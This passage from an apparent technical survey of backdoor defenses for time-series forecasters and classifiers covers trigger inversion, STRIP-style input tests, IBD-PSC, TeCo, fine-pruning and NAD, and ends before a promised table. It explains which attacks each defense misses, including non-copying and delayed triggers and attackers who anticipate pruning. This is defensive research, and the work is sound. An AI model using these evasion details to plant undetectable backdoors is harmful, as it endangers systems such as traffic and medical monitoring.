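If the backdoor makes the model copy the trigger $T$, then the model's reaction $G(T)$ is close to $T$, so the trigger is approximately a fixed point of $G$. The defender can start with a rough candidate, record the model's reaction, use that reaction as the next candidate, and repeat. This needs no loss function, so it can correct errors that a badly chosen loss has introduced.

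The iteration works only if each round brings the candidate closer to the trigger, which depends on how much of the candidate's error the model passes on to its forecast. If the model passes on 30% of any error, a value that is off by 0.02 will be off by 0.006 after one round and 0.0018 after two. If it passes on 110%, the error will grow with every round. There is some reason to expect the error to shrink, because fine-tuning trained the model to produce one particular waveform, not to reproduce the noise around it.

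An empty candidate is also a fixed point, because a history with nothing added causes no change. A poor starting candidate may therefore fade to zero, so the earlier steps have to get close first. Marzetta reported that the iteration was very effective for some triggers, but he still needed gradient descent to get nearer to the optimum. Two other teams in the top ten also used the model's reaction as a new candidate.

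None of this would work against the forecasting attacks described earlier. In a BackTime attack, a short trigger might produce a cone-shaped surge in the forecast. Step 4 would then use the cone as the next candidate, which leads the search away from the trigger because the poisoned data doesn't train the model to forecast the trigger from a cone. The trigger and the cone can even differ in length. The winner's loss and the baseline's second term also reward copying, so both would penalise the true trigger in a BackTime attack.

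### Where the best teams struggled

Kotowski and colleagues looked closely at five of the triggers. The scores below are the best any team achieved, so they combine the strengths of different methods.

| Trigger | Shape | Best score | How the top three teams did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | Inverted sine wave, one channel | 0.004 | All accurate |
| 19 | Random oscillation, one channel | 0.007 | Two accurate; ESA Sports smoothed much of the signal away |
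| 20 | Wavelet of five cycles that fades at both ends, one channel | 0.019 | Right shape, slightly misplaced in time |
| 31 | Square wave, two channels | 0.043 | One close, one too smooth, one far too small |
| 37 | No trigger (control) | 0.000 | All correct, one by manual correction |

The wavelet's position was hard to recover because the poisoned model reacts almost equally to slightly shifted versions of it. Several positions have nearly the same loss, so the search can stop at any of them. The organisers had avoided the most extreme cases, such as a short peak in the middle of an otherwise empty trigger.

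The metric penalizes such errors heavily. If the trigger is a rectangular pulse of ten steps in one channel, a team that recovers its shape and size exactly but places it ten steps late gets 20 of the 225 values completely wrong and scores 0.089. A team that answers "no trigger" gets only ten wrong and scores better, at 0.044. An auditor would much prefer the misplaced pulse, which shows the trigger's shape and size and may set off the backdoor just as well.

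The best score for the two-channel square wave was worse than the best score for any of the other 44 triggers. The third-placed team got the wave's timing right but drastically underestimated its height. Most of that team's reconstructions went no higher than 0.05, which was about right for many of the organisers' triggers but too low for this one.

The control matters most for anyone who wants to use these methods to detect backdoors. A total of 170 teams answered it perfectly, but submitting "no trigger" was enough to do so. ESA Sports set this answer to zero by hand after its search repeatedly failed to converge, and Marzetta stopped optimising. Both judgments were right, but neither gives an auditor a rule to apply to the next model. A single control also can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate, because a method that raised a false alarm on half of all clean models would still have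 an even chance of passing.

### The cost of not knowing the length

The winning method took 13 hours and 7 minutes for the 45 models on a Kaggle machine with two GPUs. ESA Sports took about an hour and the baseline 42 minutes. The winning method averaged about 17 minutes per model, which is acceptable for a security check run once before each update.

The search takes longer when the auditor knows less about the trigger. Repeating it for 20 possible trigger lengths would take almost six hours per model, and unknown delays would multiply that time again. The number of possible channel combinations grows even faster. Three channels have seven, ten have 1,023, and the 358 sensors of PEMS03 have too many to list. Testing channels one at a time avoids this growth, but works only if the backdoor reacts to a single channel. Kotowski and colleagues also conclude that these searches don't scale well,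 and propose that future contests include several triggers per model, varying delays, and attacks such as BackTime and BadTime.

### Backdoors that don't copy

A search for the triggers of BackTime and the attacks modelled on it would need a different assumption. These attacks create the false future by adding a fixed template to the last genuine reading, so a defender could look for a pattern that gives the forecast the same shape relative to that reading, whatever the earlier history. The search would need to limit the pattern's size, because a very large input might also produce the same forecast every time. It would suit the fixed triggers of the Random attack and the forecasting version of FreqBack better than BackTime's triggers, which vary.

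Even this weaker assumption does not always hold. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that separates the trigger from the target pattern in time and across variables. A defender who checks only the steps right after the trigger, in the same channels, could miss the effect completely.

Wang, Zhong and colleagues developed TrojanScope, a detector for backdoored forecasters, and submitted it to the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, then withdrew it. Nguyen and colleagues group it with the ESA competition as work on fixed triggers that relies on clean models and clean data. The withdrawal doesn't show that the method fails, but without an accepted paper, its results deserve less weight than those of the ESA competition, whose triggers and code are public. Nothing in Nguyen and colleagues' description suggests that TrojanScope handles triggers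 that vary or backdoors that don't copy the trigger.

### IMS, a repair method with a trigger search inside

The comparison by Nguyen and colleagues includes one method that searches for triggers, Invertible Masking using Selection (IMS), although its purpose is to repair the model. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2025) introduced IMS for image classifiers. It uses masks that can switch off individual filters. One mask is meant to remove the backdoor and keep the model's normal performance, and an inverse mask is meant to do the opposite.

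IMS alternates between two tasks. It first looks for a small change $\delta$ to each clean image that alters the full model's prediction but gets the same prediction from the full model and the inverse-masked one:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty<\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{disagree}}\big(f(x+\delta),f(x)\big)+\mathcal{L}_{\text{agree}}\big(f(x+\delta),f_{\text{inverse}}(x+\delta)\big)$$

The inverse mask has removed filters needed for ordinary classification, so such a change probably works through the backdoor. IMS then adjusts the masks so that the repaired model gives the altered image its original label. Because IMS finds a separate change for each image rather than one trigger that an engineer could inspect, its results are only indirect evidence about trigger inversion.

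Nguyen and colleagues adapted it to forecasting by measuring agreement as $e^{-\alpha d}$, where $d$ is the mean squared difference between two forecasts. This may weaken the search. A change to an image succeeds only if the classifier then assigns the image to another class, whereas almost any change that moves a forecast far enough counts as disagreement, even if it has nothing to do with a backdoor.

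The table shows the FDER on PEMS03, where 0.5 means no net gain.

| Attack | FEDformer | SimpleTM | TimesNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.399 | 0.466 |
| FreqBack | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.436 | 0.479 |
| BackTime | 0.586 | 0.500 | 0.441 | 0.509 |

IMS didn't help, and in most of these runs it seems to have done almost nothing. Under the Random and FreqBack attacks, neither the clean error nor the distance from the attacker's target changed by more than 0.012 on FEDformer or SimpleTM. The deviations under BackTime probably come from comparing two different sets of undefended models, as explained earlier. TimesNet's low scores under the other two attacks may have a similar cause, since every defense raised TimesNet's clean error under those attacks. On Weather, IMS never changed any forecaster's clean error by more than 0.02.

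### Did the trigger get smeared?

IMS searches all channels at once, although the attacker has poisoned only some. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that it may fail because this spreads the reconstructed trigger over clean channels and dilutes its signal.

A simple case shows how this could happen. Suppose the forecast reacts to each of 107 poisoned channels with strength 1 and to each of 251 clean ones with strength 0.5, because a forecaster makes some use of every sensor. The smallest change (by sum of squares) that produces a given effect spreads over the channels in proportion to these strengths. The share of its squared size that falls on clean channels is

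$$\frac{251\times 0.5^2}{107\times 1^2+251\times 0.5^2}\approx 0.37$$

More than a third of the reconstruction would be in places where no trigger exists.

Smearing is plausible, but it doesn't explain well why IMS left so many models unchanged. A smeared trigger should mislead the repair step into switching off the wrong filters, and that would normally alter the clean forecasts. The mask itself offers another explanation. For each filter, IMS learns a mask value $a$ and a sharing value $s$, both between 0 and 1, and multiplies the filter's output by

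$$a'=\sigma\big(k(a-0.5)\big)+s\,\sigma\big(k(0.5-a)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and $k$ sets how steeply. If $s=1$, the two parts always add up to 1 and the filter stays on, whatever the value of $a$. This is intentional, as it protects filters that both the backdoor and the ordinary task use. But if the search ends with $s$ near 1 almost everywhere, IMS returns nearly the same network it was given.

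The forecasters' design may contribute. Dunnett and colleagues developed IMS mainly for convolutional networks and report only preliminary results for Transformers, which rely on attention. FEDformer and SimpleTM are Transformer-based, so IMS may have had little to switch off in them. Design can't be the full explanation, because TimesNet is convolutional and also stayed the same on Weather. Checking the final mask values would quickly show whether IMS pruned anything.

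The ESA competition gives some idea of how well a search can work if it locates the affected channels first. Among the 29 triggers that counted towards the ranking, the best scores averaged 0.015 for triggers in one of the three channels, 0.019 for those in two and 0.016 for those in all three, so leaving some channels clean made little difference once teams had identified the affected ones. It is unclear whether the same approach would find 107 poisoned sensors among 358, particularly if the backdoor responds only when many of them carry the trigger together.

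## Testing inputs at run time by perturbing them

A defender who finds no trigger in the data or the model can still check each input as it arrives, usually by perturbing it many times and comparing the model's outputs. Many of these tests need only the outputs, so they suit someone who rents a model online and cannot see its weights or training data. The tests do not remove the backdoor, so they must keep running as long as the model is in use.

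### How STRIP works

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, proposed the best-known test of this kind for image classifiers. It exploits the fact that most triggers work on any input. If a sticker makes a model label every picture "speed limit", it will probably still do so when the defender lays another picture over the first. The test has four steps:

1. Blend the incoming input with $N$ clean examples, one at a time.
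2. Run the model on the $N$ blends and record the probability $y_{n,i}$ that it gives to each label $i$ for each blend $n$.
3. Compute the average entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when the model puts all its probability on one label:

$$H=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i}$$

4. Flag the input if $H$ is below a threshold.

The defender sets the threshold using only clean inputs, for example at the value that 1% of them fall below. The false rejection rate (FRR) is the share of clean inputs that the test flags, here 1%. The false acceptance rate (FAR) is the share of triggered inputs that pass.

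Suppose a classifier labels heartbeats as normal, type A or type B. The table shows made-up probabilities for these labels, in that order, for four blends of a clean type A beat and four blends of the same beat after adding a trigger meant to make the classifier label it "normal".

| Blend | Clean beat | Entropy | Triggered beat | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 / 0.20 / 0.10 | 1.16 | 0.98 / 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.16 |
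| 2 | 0.10 / 0.80 / 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.99 / 0.005 / 0.005 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.30 / 0.40 / 0.30 | 1.57 | 0.96 / 0.02 / 0.02 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.50 / 0.30 / 0.20 | 1.49 | 0.98 / 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Average | | 1.28 | | 0.17 |

With a threshold of 0.4, the test accepts the clean beat and flags the triggered one.

The formula averages the model's uncertainty about each blend, so it doesn't directly measure whether the label changes from one blend to the next. If the model labeled half of a clean beat's blends "normal" and the other half "type A", each with 99% confidence, $H$ would be only 0.08 and the test would wrongly flag the beat. STRIP therefore works only if the model is uncertain about blends of clean inputs.

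Perturbation tests work on images. With the false rejection rate (the share of clean inputs rejected) at 1%, Gao and colleagues measured a false acceptance rate (the share of triggered inputs accepted) of 0% on CIFAR-10 and on traffic signs, and 1.85% in the worst case on handwritten digits. Using faint or large triggers didn't help the attacker much. Even when the trigger was a cartoon spread over the whole picture at 70% transparency, there was a narrow gap in entropy between clean images (at least 0.0035) and triggered ones (at most 0.0024).

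### Blending two series

Two time series can cancel each other out when blended, unlike two photographs. If a defender averages two sine waves of the same height and period, the result has $|\cos(\varphi/2)|$ times the original height, where $\varphi$ is the phase difference. Aligned waves keep their full height, waves a quarter of a cycle apart keep 71%, and waves half a cycle apart cancel out completely.

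Heartbeats have sharp peaks, so averaging two misaligned beats gives two peaks of half the height. Each time step of the blend also mixes two different moments of the heart's cycle, so the signal changes over time in a way that neither original does. A classifier might confidently call all these blends abnormal. Clean inputs would then have low entropy too, and to avoid flagging them, the defender would have to lower the threshold until many triggered inputs passed. Aligning the beats before blending should reduce this problem.

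Blending can also weaken the trigger. If the trigger is a low-amplitude wave added to the series, averaging the series with another recording halves the wave and puts the other recording's content on top of it. Adding the two series at full strength leaves the wave intact but makes the whole signal larger, so a model that rescales its inputs will still shrink the wave. Whether the backdoor still activates depends on how far the trigger's original strength exceeds the minimum needed.

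### STRIP on spoken digits

*Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (Gao, Kim and colleagues, 2019) tested STRIP on sound recordings, which are time series. Each recording was one second long and contained a spoken digit from zero to nine. The trigger was a fixed piece of noise that resembled background sound. One classifier read the waveform directly, and another read a spectrogram, a picture of the sound's frequencies over time. The attack succeeded on 98.4% of triggered recordings with the first classifier and 99.4% with the second. The researchers perturbed each input by adding other recordings to it, 100 in all.

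The table shows the FAR at four FRR settings. The columns marked "working triggers" leave out missed recordings that did not produce the attacker's label.

| FRR | Waveform, all | Waveform, working triggers | Spectrogram, all | Spectrogram, working triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.05% | 2.40% | 4.65% | 4.65% |
| 3% | 5.30% | 3.55% | 5.45% | 5.45% |
| 1% | 7.10% | 5.35% | 7.80% | 7.75% |
| 0.5% | 9.85% | 8.05% | 9.35% | 9.25% |

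STRIP transfers to this task, though it misses more triggers than on CIFAR-10. At an FRR of 3%, its average FAR for audio is 4.5% over both models. The paper's summary gives an average of 3.55%, but that is for the waveform model alone.

Speech may be an easy case for blending. When two people talk at once, their sound waves add up, so a blended recording resembles something a microphone could pick up, whereas an ordinary ECG records only one heart. Tests on heartbeats, brain signals or activity data would therefore be better evidence about medical and sensor classifiers than this speech test.

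STRIP also works less well against weaker attacks. It missed no triggered images on Gao and colleagues' own image models, where the attack always worked. They also tested a publicly available traffic-sign model whose backdoor worked on 97.4% of triggered images, and STRIP missed 7.3% of them at an FRR of 3%. Many attacks on time-series classifiers are much weaker than both of these. In the 2022 experiments by Jiang and colleagues, the fixed burst of extreme values worked on about half the inputs, so STRIP would probably miss many inputs containing it, including some that the model assigns to the attacker's label.

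Two-class models need a small change to the procedure. If a classifier's only classes are "normal" and "abnormal", about half of randomly chosen examples may share the input's class, and blending the input with those examples barely changes the prediction. In a test on film reviews, where the perturbation replaces words, Gao and colleagues took the replacement words only from reviews of the opposite class. At an FRR of 3%, this cut the FAR from 10.3% to 2.05%. A defender could do the same with heartbeats by blending each beat that the model classifies as normal with abnormal ones.

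### Triggers tied to their input

The speech results cover only fixed triggers. Gao and colleagues restrict their claims to triggers that work on any input, which sample-specific triggers such as TSBA's may not do. After blending, a TSBA wave sits on content it wasn't designed for. If it stops working there, the triggered series will behave like a clean one and pass the test. The test could still work if the classifier has learned to react to something that all TSBA waves share. Measuring how often a wave made for one series also works on another would show which is closer to the truth.

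Gao and colleagues built a CIFAR-10 backdoor that worked on 98.2% of triggered images from seven source classes but on fewer than 20% from the two other classes they tried. They concluded that STRIP would probably fail against it, because a defender who has never seen a triggered image couldn't set a suitable threshold. A similar trigger in a time-series model would suit an attacker who wants to hide only one type of arrhythmia.

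### A forecaster has no label entropy

Forecasts usually come without probabilities, so a defender can't compute the entropy $H$. Nguyen and colleagues used the spread of the forecasts instead, treating a low spread as the sign of a trigger. They blended each test window with 100 clean windows drawn from a pool of 10,000, computed the normalised variance of the 100 forecasts, and averaged it over all channels and future steps. They tried three mixing strengths.

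This looks like a small change, but it measures something else. Entropy describes how unsure a classifier is about one blend, while variance describes how much the forecasts differ between blends. The new score also has a basic weakness, which a linear forecaster $f(x)=Ax+b$ makes easy to see. If $x_n$ is a clean window and $\alpha$ the mixing strength, then

$$\text{Var}_n\big[f\big((1-\alpha)x+\alpha x_n\big)\big]=\alpha^2\,\text{Var}_n\big[f(x_n)\big]$$

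For a linear forecaster, the variance doesn't depend on the input $x$, so it is the same for every window, clean or triggered, and the test does no better than chance. Real forecasters aren't linear, but the score can detect a trigger only through their nonlinearity. Dividing the variance by the size of the forecast to normalise it may make the test worse, because any forecast of heavy traffic will then look suspicious.

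A second problem is that the target in attacks on forecasters usually changes with the input, whereas a backdoored classifier gives the same label to any input with the trigger. In BackTime and the attacks modelled on it, the target starts from the last genuine reading. Suppose that reading is 200 vehicles, and the defender averages the window with each of two clean ones whose readings at the same step are 100 and 300. The blends have readings of 150 and 250. Even if the backdoor works perfectly on both, the two forecasts will be 100 vehicles apart, just like those of a clean model that follows the latest reading.

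Subtracting each forecast's first value before computing the variance might make the idea behind STRIP work against these attacks. If the trigger survives blending, the cone it adds to every blend's forecast would then be detectable.

### Corrupting the input and scaling the model

*Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (2023) introduced TeCo, which applies several kinds of corruption to an image, such as noise or blur, and gradually makes each one stronger. In a backdoored model, clean images withstand all the corruptions about equally well, but triggered images withstand some much better than others. TeCo flags inputs with uneven robustness, using only the model's predicted labels and no clean data.

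For forecasting, Nguyen and colleagues measured how far each of four corruptions moved the forecast: adding noise, blanking out the end of the history, shuffling nearby steps, and smoothing. These are large changes to a history of 12 steps. The strongest smoothing averages over nine steps, and the strongest blanking removes the last 40% of the history, which is about the length of a four-step trigger but also contains the readings that matter most for an accurate forecast.

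*IBD-PSC* (2024) perturbs the model instead of the input. It multiplies the learned scale and shift values in some of the network's normalisation layers by a constant, and flags inputs for which the model's confidence hardly changes. On CIFAR-10, it separated clean from triggered images almost perfectly for three attacks once the constant reached 1.5. The forecasting version scales the last normalisation layers and measures how much the forecast changes.

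### Results on three forecasting datasets

The table gives AUROC averaged over FEDformer, SimpleTM and TimesNet, and the time each method took for 200 inputs.

| Dataset | Method | Random | BackTime | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | STRIP | 0.518 | 0.501 | 278.3 |
| PEMS03 | TeCo | 0.563 | 0.478 | 38.4 |
| PEMS03 | IBD-PSC | 0.364 | 0.486 | 9.9 |
| Weather | STRIP | 0.300 | 0.497 | 198.5 |
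| Weather | TeCo | 0.581 | 0.547 | 25.4 |
| Weather | IBD-PSC | 0.317 | 0.390 | 9.8 |
| ETTm1 | STRIP | 0.490 | 0.477 | 205.5 |
| ETTm1 | TeCo | 0.614 | 0.524 | 25.4 |
| ETTm1 | IBD-PSC | 0.378 | 0.486 | 9.7 |

None of these averages is high enough to be useful in practice. The highest is TeCo's, at 0.551. The F1 scores are no better. Their highest average is 0.591, below the 0.67 that flagging every input would score on an evenly mixed test set.

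The Random attack's fixed trigger should be the easiest case for STRIP, but STRIP did no better against it than against BackTime's varying triggers. That fits the two problems above, since neither depends on whether the trigger varies. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the failure partly to channel-level signal dilution. Averaging the variance over all channels must weaken the score to some degree, but this dilution pulls the AUROC towards 0.5, so it can't explain a value of 0.300.

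### Scores far below chance

Such a low AUROC suggests that the score tends to rate clean inputs as more suspicious than inputs containing the trigger, and the results for individual forecasters on Weather show how strong this effect can be.

| Method | Attack | FEDformer | SimpleTM | TimesNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Random | 0.422 | 0.308 | 0.171 |
| STRIP | FreqBack | 0.526 | 0.737 | 0.505 |
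| STRIP | BackTime | 0.527 | 0.420 | 0.545 |
| TeCo | Random | 0.599 | 0.747 | 0.398 |
| TeCo | FreqBack | 0.587 | 0.439 | 0.372 |
| TeCo | BackTime | 0.442 | 0.770 | 0.431 |
| IBD-PSC | Random | 0.331 | 0.047 | 0.573 |
| IBD-PSC | FreqBack | 0.455 | 0.055 | 0.596 |
| IBD-PSC | BackTime | 0.362 | 0.245 | 0.563 |

IBD-PSC's AUROC of 0.047 on SimpleTM would become 0.953 if the sign of its score were reversed, which would make it a very good detector. Chance is unlikely to explain an AUROC so far below 0.5, because the standard error would be about 0.04 even if Nguyen and colleagues used only 200 inputs, half of them triggered.

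The reversal for IBD-PSC may occur because forecasts, unlike a classifier's probabilities, have no upper limit. Since a probability can't exceed 1, a very confident prediction barely changes when the defender scales up the layers that produce it. In a forecasting model, if the layers after the scaled ones are roughly linear, multiplying by 1.5 changes a clean forecast of 0.4 (in standardised units) by 0.2 and a false surge of 2.0 by 1.0, so the triggered input looks less stable than the clean one. Dividing each change by the size of the forecast would test this explanation.

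STRIP's reversal may come from triggers that only sometimes survive blending. Suppose the backdoor still works in a share $p$ of the blends and moves the forecast by $\Delta$ when it does. This adds $p(1-p)\Delta^2$ to the variance of the forecasts, which is zero if the trigger always works and largest if it works half the time. A trigger that survives in about half the blends therefore makes an input's forecasts vary more than a clean input's. How often the trigger survives depends on the attack and the forecaster, so whether backdoored inputs score higher or lower than clean ones should depend on them too.

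A defender can't tell from clean data whether to reverse the score. To find out, they could train a second forecaster with their own trigger and see how the score behaves. With STRIP on SimpleTM, a fixed random trigger would lead them to reverse the score, raising its AUROC from 0.308 to 0.692. But if the real attacker used FreqBack, the reversed score would have an AUROC of 0.263, far worse than guessing. The same procedure would work better for IBD-PSC on SimpleTM, where the reversed score gets 0.945 against FreqBack and 0.755 against BackTime, but only 0.440 against the Manhattan attack.

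Reversing the direction of IBD-PSC's score in every case would give it a mean AUROC of 0.576 across all datasets, all forecasters and four attacks, compared with 0.532 for TeCo. But this direction was chosen after seeing the results, so the advantage would need to be confirmed on new datasets and forecasters.

A defender who doesn't know the direction can instead flag scores that are unusually high or unusually low. If clean and triggered inputs both have normally distributed scores with the same spread, and the defender accepts a 5% false alarm rate, this two-sided test would catch about 66% of triggered inputs in IBD-PSC's best case, compared with 77% for a defender who knew the direction. With STRIP's 0.308, it would catch about 11%, compared with 17%. So a two-sided test could be useful for the few very strong reversals, but not for the typical ones.

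### The cost of checking every input

STRIP took 278 seconds for 200 inputs on PEMS03, compared with 2.5 seconds for the forecaster alone. Nguyen and colleagues consider such delays impractical for real-time forecasting. The delay is less of a problem on their own datasets, because STRIP needs about 1.4 seconds per forecast, one forecast covers all 358 sensors, and new readings arrive only every five minutes. It would matter in a system that has to react within a fraction of a second.

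The test's running time depends mostly on the number of blends, which the defender can reduce. Gao and colleagues found that ten were enough for the waveform classifier, where the test took 2.56 milliseconds, compared with 1.58 for an ordinary prediction. They chose ten by adding blends until the spread of entropies for clean inputs stopped changing much, which requires no triggered inputs. On PEMS03, TeCo and IBD-PSC are already faster than the blending test, at about 0.19 and 0.05 seconds per forecast.

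False alarms are likely to be the greater burden. A traffic centre that makes a forecast every five minutes makes 288 a day. Even with no attacks, its staff would have to deal with about 14 false alarms a day at an FRR of 5%, or about three at 1%.

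## Repairing a trained model by pruning and fine-tuning

A defender can try to remove the backdoor by changing the model's weights instead of checking every input. This requires the model and some clean data, but not the original training set. The three best-known methods are fine-tuning, fine-pruning and neural attention distillation (NAD).

### Removing filters that clean data never uses

Fine-tuning means training the model a little longer on clean examples, in the hope that it forgets the backdoor. This can fail for a simple reason. Suppose one filter responds only to the trigger, with output

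$$h=\max(0,\,w\cdot x+b)$$

On clean inputs, $w\cdot x+b$ is negative and $h$ is 0. Small changes to $w$, $b$, or the weights that later layers apply to $h$ then don't affect the training error, so gradient descent doesn't change these parameters. After fine-tuning, the filter still responds to the trigger much as before.

*Fine-Pruning* (2018) reports that fine-tuning alone did not always work, and combines it with pruning:

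1. Run $N$ clean examples through the model and compute each filter's average activity. For a series with $T$ steps, this is $a_k=\frac{1}{NT}\sum_{i}\sum_{t}|h_{k,t}(x_i)|$.
2. Switch off the least active filters first, and continue until accuracy on clean data has dropped too far.
3. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean data to recover some of the lost accuracy.

An attacker who expects pruning can train the backdoor into filters that ordinary inputs also use. Pruning can't isolate such a backdoor, but fine-tuning can alter it because those filters are active on clean data. *Fine-Pruning* found that, against this kind of attacker, fine-tuning alone worked as well as fine-tuning combined with pruning. Pruning is useful against attackers who did not prepare for it, but a defender can't know whether an attacker has prepared.

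NAD fine-tunes a copy of the model and uses it as a teacher for the original, the student. The student trains on the same clean data, with an extra penalty for responding in different places than the teacher. For a series, a layer's response is a curve over time:

$$A_t=\sum_k h_{k,t}^2,\qquad \mathcal{L}=\ell+\beta\sum_{\text{layers}}\left\|\frac{A^{\text{student}}}{\|A^{\text{student}}\|}-\frac{A^{\text{teacher}}}{\|A^{\text{teacher}}\|}\right\|$$

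Dividing each curve by its length means that only the pattern of the response counts, not its overall strength.

### Inactive units in other kinds of network

Many time-series models have no convolutional filters to rank. In a recurrent network, a unit's output usually lies between −1 and 1, so its average can be zero even if the output varies widely. Averaging absolute values fixes this. But some recurrent units can store a value for many steps while a gate blocks their output, so an important unit may still look inactive.

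In a transformer, the closest equivalent of a filter is a hidden unit in the layers between the attention steps. Attention heads are harder to rank because they are never dormant. A head's attention weights always add up to 1, so a head that detects a trigger has to attend to something else when the trigger is absent.

FEDformer, one of the three main forecasters in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, learns separate weights for different frequencies. Low activity at one of these frequencies means that clean data contains little of it. But a one-step spike has equal energy at every frequency, and other short triggers also spread their energy widely across frequencies, so there may be no frequency found only in the trigger. FreqBack makes this problem worse by choosing frequencies to which the model already reacts strongly.

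Researchers have worked around these differences in ways that weaken the original idea. For recurrent and self-attention classifiers, Huang and colleagues switched to weight pruning, which removes single connections instead of whole units. Nguyen and colleagues pruned units in order of activity in all their forecasters, but they don't say what counts as a unit in each design.

### One network on images and series

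The earlier comparison of images and time series focused on sample-specific attacks. This table covers all the attacks that Jiang and colleagues tested on ResNet-34 in their 2024 study. It gives ASR and then CA as percentages, averaged over nine attacks on CIFAR-10, five on GTSRB and three on each time-series dataset.

| Dataset | No defense | Fine-pruning | NAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 98.6 / 85.6 | 75.2 / 82.2 | 17.1 / 79.9 |
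| GTSRB (images) | 99.3 / 96.9 | 94.6 / 86.6 | 16.6 / 88.6 |
| ArabicDigits (series) | 92.4 / 75.0 | 42.4 / 61.8 | 30.7 / 69.6 |
| ECG5000 (series) | 91.0 / 90.9 | 36.0 / 63.5 | 23.8 / 72.5 |
| UWave (series) | 92.6 / 83.0 | 32.5 / 72.6 | 21.8 / 75.9 |

Fine-pruning seems to work much better on time series than on images, while NAD seems to work slightly worse. NAD still left a lower attack success rate than fine-pruning on every dataset. ABL and E2ABL, which train a new model from the poisoned data, did better than both.

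The averages depend heavily on the choice of attacks. The next table shows the ASR remaining on the series after fine-pruning, then after NAD. TimeTrojan-FGSM computes its trigger from the model's gradients, while TimeTrojan-DE uses the evolutionary search described earlier.

| Attack | ArabicDigits | ECG5000 | UWave |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeTrojan-FGSM | 21.1 / 7.6 | 20.0 / 8.1 | 14.5 / 5.6 |
| TimeTrojan-DE | 42.8 / 26.8 | 29.4 / 18.2 | 28.4 / 11.3 |
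| TSBA | 63.2 / 57.6 | 58.7 / 45.2 | 54.7 / 48.5 |

Two of the three time-series attacks are versions of TimeTrojan, which lowers the published averages. Fine-pruning's average attack success rate on time series would be 18.5% with TimeTrojan-FGSM alone and 58.9% with TSBA alone. None of the nine image attacks on CIFAR-10 has an exact counterpart among the three time-series attacks.

### Removal or general damage?

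Pruning that selectively removes the backdoor should reduce the attack success rate (ASR) by a much larger proportion than clean accuracy (CA), whereas pruning that harms the whole network equally should reduce both by similar proportions. Comparing the two drops is a crude measure because even a model that guesses gets some answers right, but it separates the cases well.

By this measure too, the ECG5000 result for TSBA looks like general damage, because the classifier kept 65% of its clean accuracy and 59% of its attack success rate. On UWave with TimeTrojan-FGSM, the classifier kept 89% of its clean accuracy but only 17% of its attack success rate, so pruning seems to have weakened the backdoor much more than it hurt the ordinary task.

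The loss of clean accuracy also can't explain the whole gap between time series and images. Fine-pruning lowered CA by 10.3 points on the image dataset GTSRB and 10.4 points on the time-series dataset UWave, but the average ASR was 94.6% on GTSRB and 32.5% on UWave. The sample-specific attacks compared earlier show a similar pattern. Backdoors in these time-series models seem easier to disrupt, although the attacks and datasets differ in too many ways to say why.

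The rule for when to stop pruning makes the ECG5000 result hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues pruned the last convolutional layer until CA fell below what seems to be the lowest CA among the undefended models on the same dataset. On CIFAR-10 that minimum was 82.9%, and the pruned models ended between 81.2% and 83.0%, about where the rule should leave them. On ECG5000 the minimum was 86.4%, but all three pruned models ended at about 63% or 64%.

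The model attacked with TimeTrojan-DE started at exactly 86.4% accuracy, so pruning should have stopped at the first loss of accuracy, but the model ended at 63.1%. Perhaps each pruning step removed many filters at once, or accuracy collapsed when one important filter was removed. Undoing the last step might have recovered most of the lost accuracy. Jiang and colleagues also don't mention fine-tuning the model after pruning, so the results may not show what the full method can do.

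Fine-pruning lowered the unattacked model's CA on ECG5000 only from 99.6% to 95.5%. Because 95.5% is far above the 86.4% limit, this model evidently lost fewer filters or recovered better. A hospital shouldn't use this small loss to estimate how much accuracy its own model would lose. It also couldn't apply the stopping rule, which requires a set of models with known attacks, because it has only one suspect model.

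### A second test on five architectures

Huang and colleagues pruned 30% of each classifier's neurons, then fine-tuned it on the training set for ten epochs. They reported results for each stage separately. Each table entry gives ASR, then CA, averaged over seven datasets and five architectures. Attacks with the fixed noise segment used random target labels, while TSBA and FreqBack each used one target label per model.

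| Attack | Before | After pruning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed noise segment | 68.2 / 70.6 | 48.8 / 44.7 | 40.5 / 63.0 |
| TSBA | 95.2 / 76.3 | 73.1 / 51.0 | 53.0 / 66.4 |
| FreqBack | 99.2 / 81.0 | 76.4 / 58.6 | 79.9 / 70.2 |

Pruning harmed the ordinary task more than the backdoor. Under TSBA, for example, it cut CA by a third but ASR by less than a quarter. Fine-tuning then restored much of the accuracy and, for the first two attacks, weakened the backdoor further. The fixed-segment attack weakened most on UWave, where its ASR fell from 44.8% to 15.9%, close to the one in seven expected from guessing among the wrong labels.

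The TSBA results are close to those from ResNet-34. On UWave, Huang and colleagues got a final ASR of 55.4% and lost 18 points of CA, while the other study got 54.7% and lost 16 points. The attack therefore still worked on more than half of triggered gestures for two groups using different networks. The high starting ASR also shows that TSBA looked weak in the earlier comparison largely because each sample had a random target label.

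Fine-tuning raised FreqBack's ASR on five of the seven datasets. This could mean that the backdoor returned, but the triggers may also be working as adversarial examples, which are small changes that can fool even a model with no backdoor. FreqBack optimises a trigger for each test series against the model, much as one would construct an adversarial example. When fine-tuning restores the features that the classifier normally uses, it may also restore the model's ordinary vulnerability to such changes. One would have to test the same triggers on a clean model to find out how much of the 79.9% ASR comes from a backdoor.

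### Forecasters gain from fine-tuning, and little from pruning

Nguyen and colleagues gave all three repair methods clean versions of 5% of the training windows. For fine-pruning, they removed units in small steps until the error on clean validation windows exceeded a set limit. Each cell of the table gives the FDER for fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD, averaged over three forecasters.

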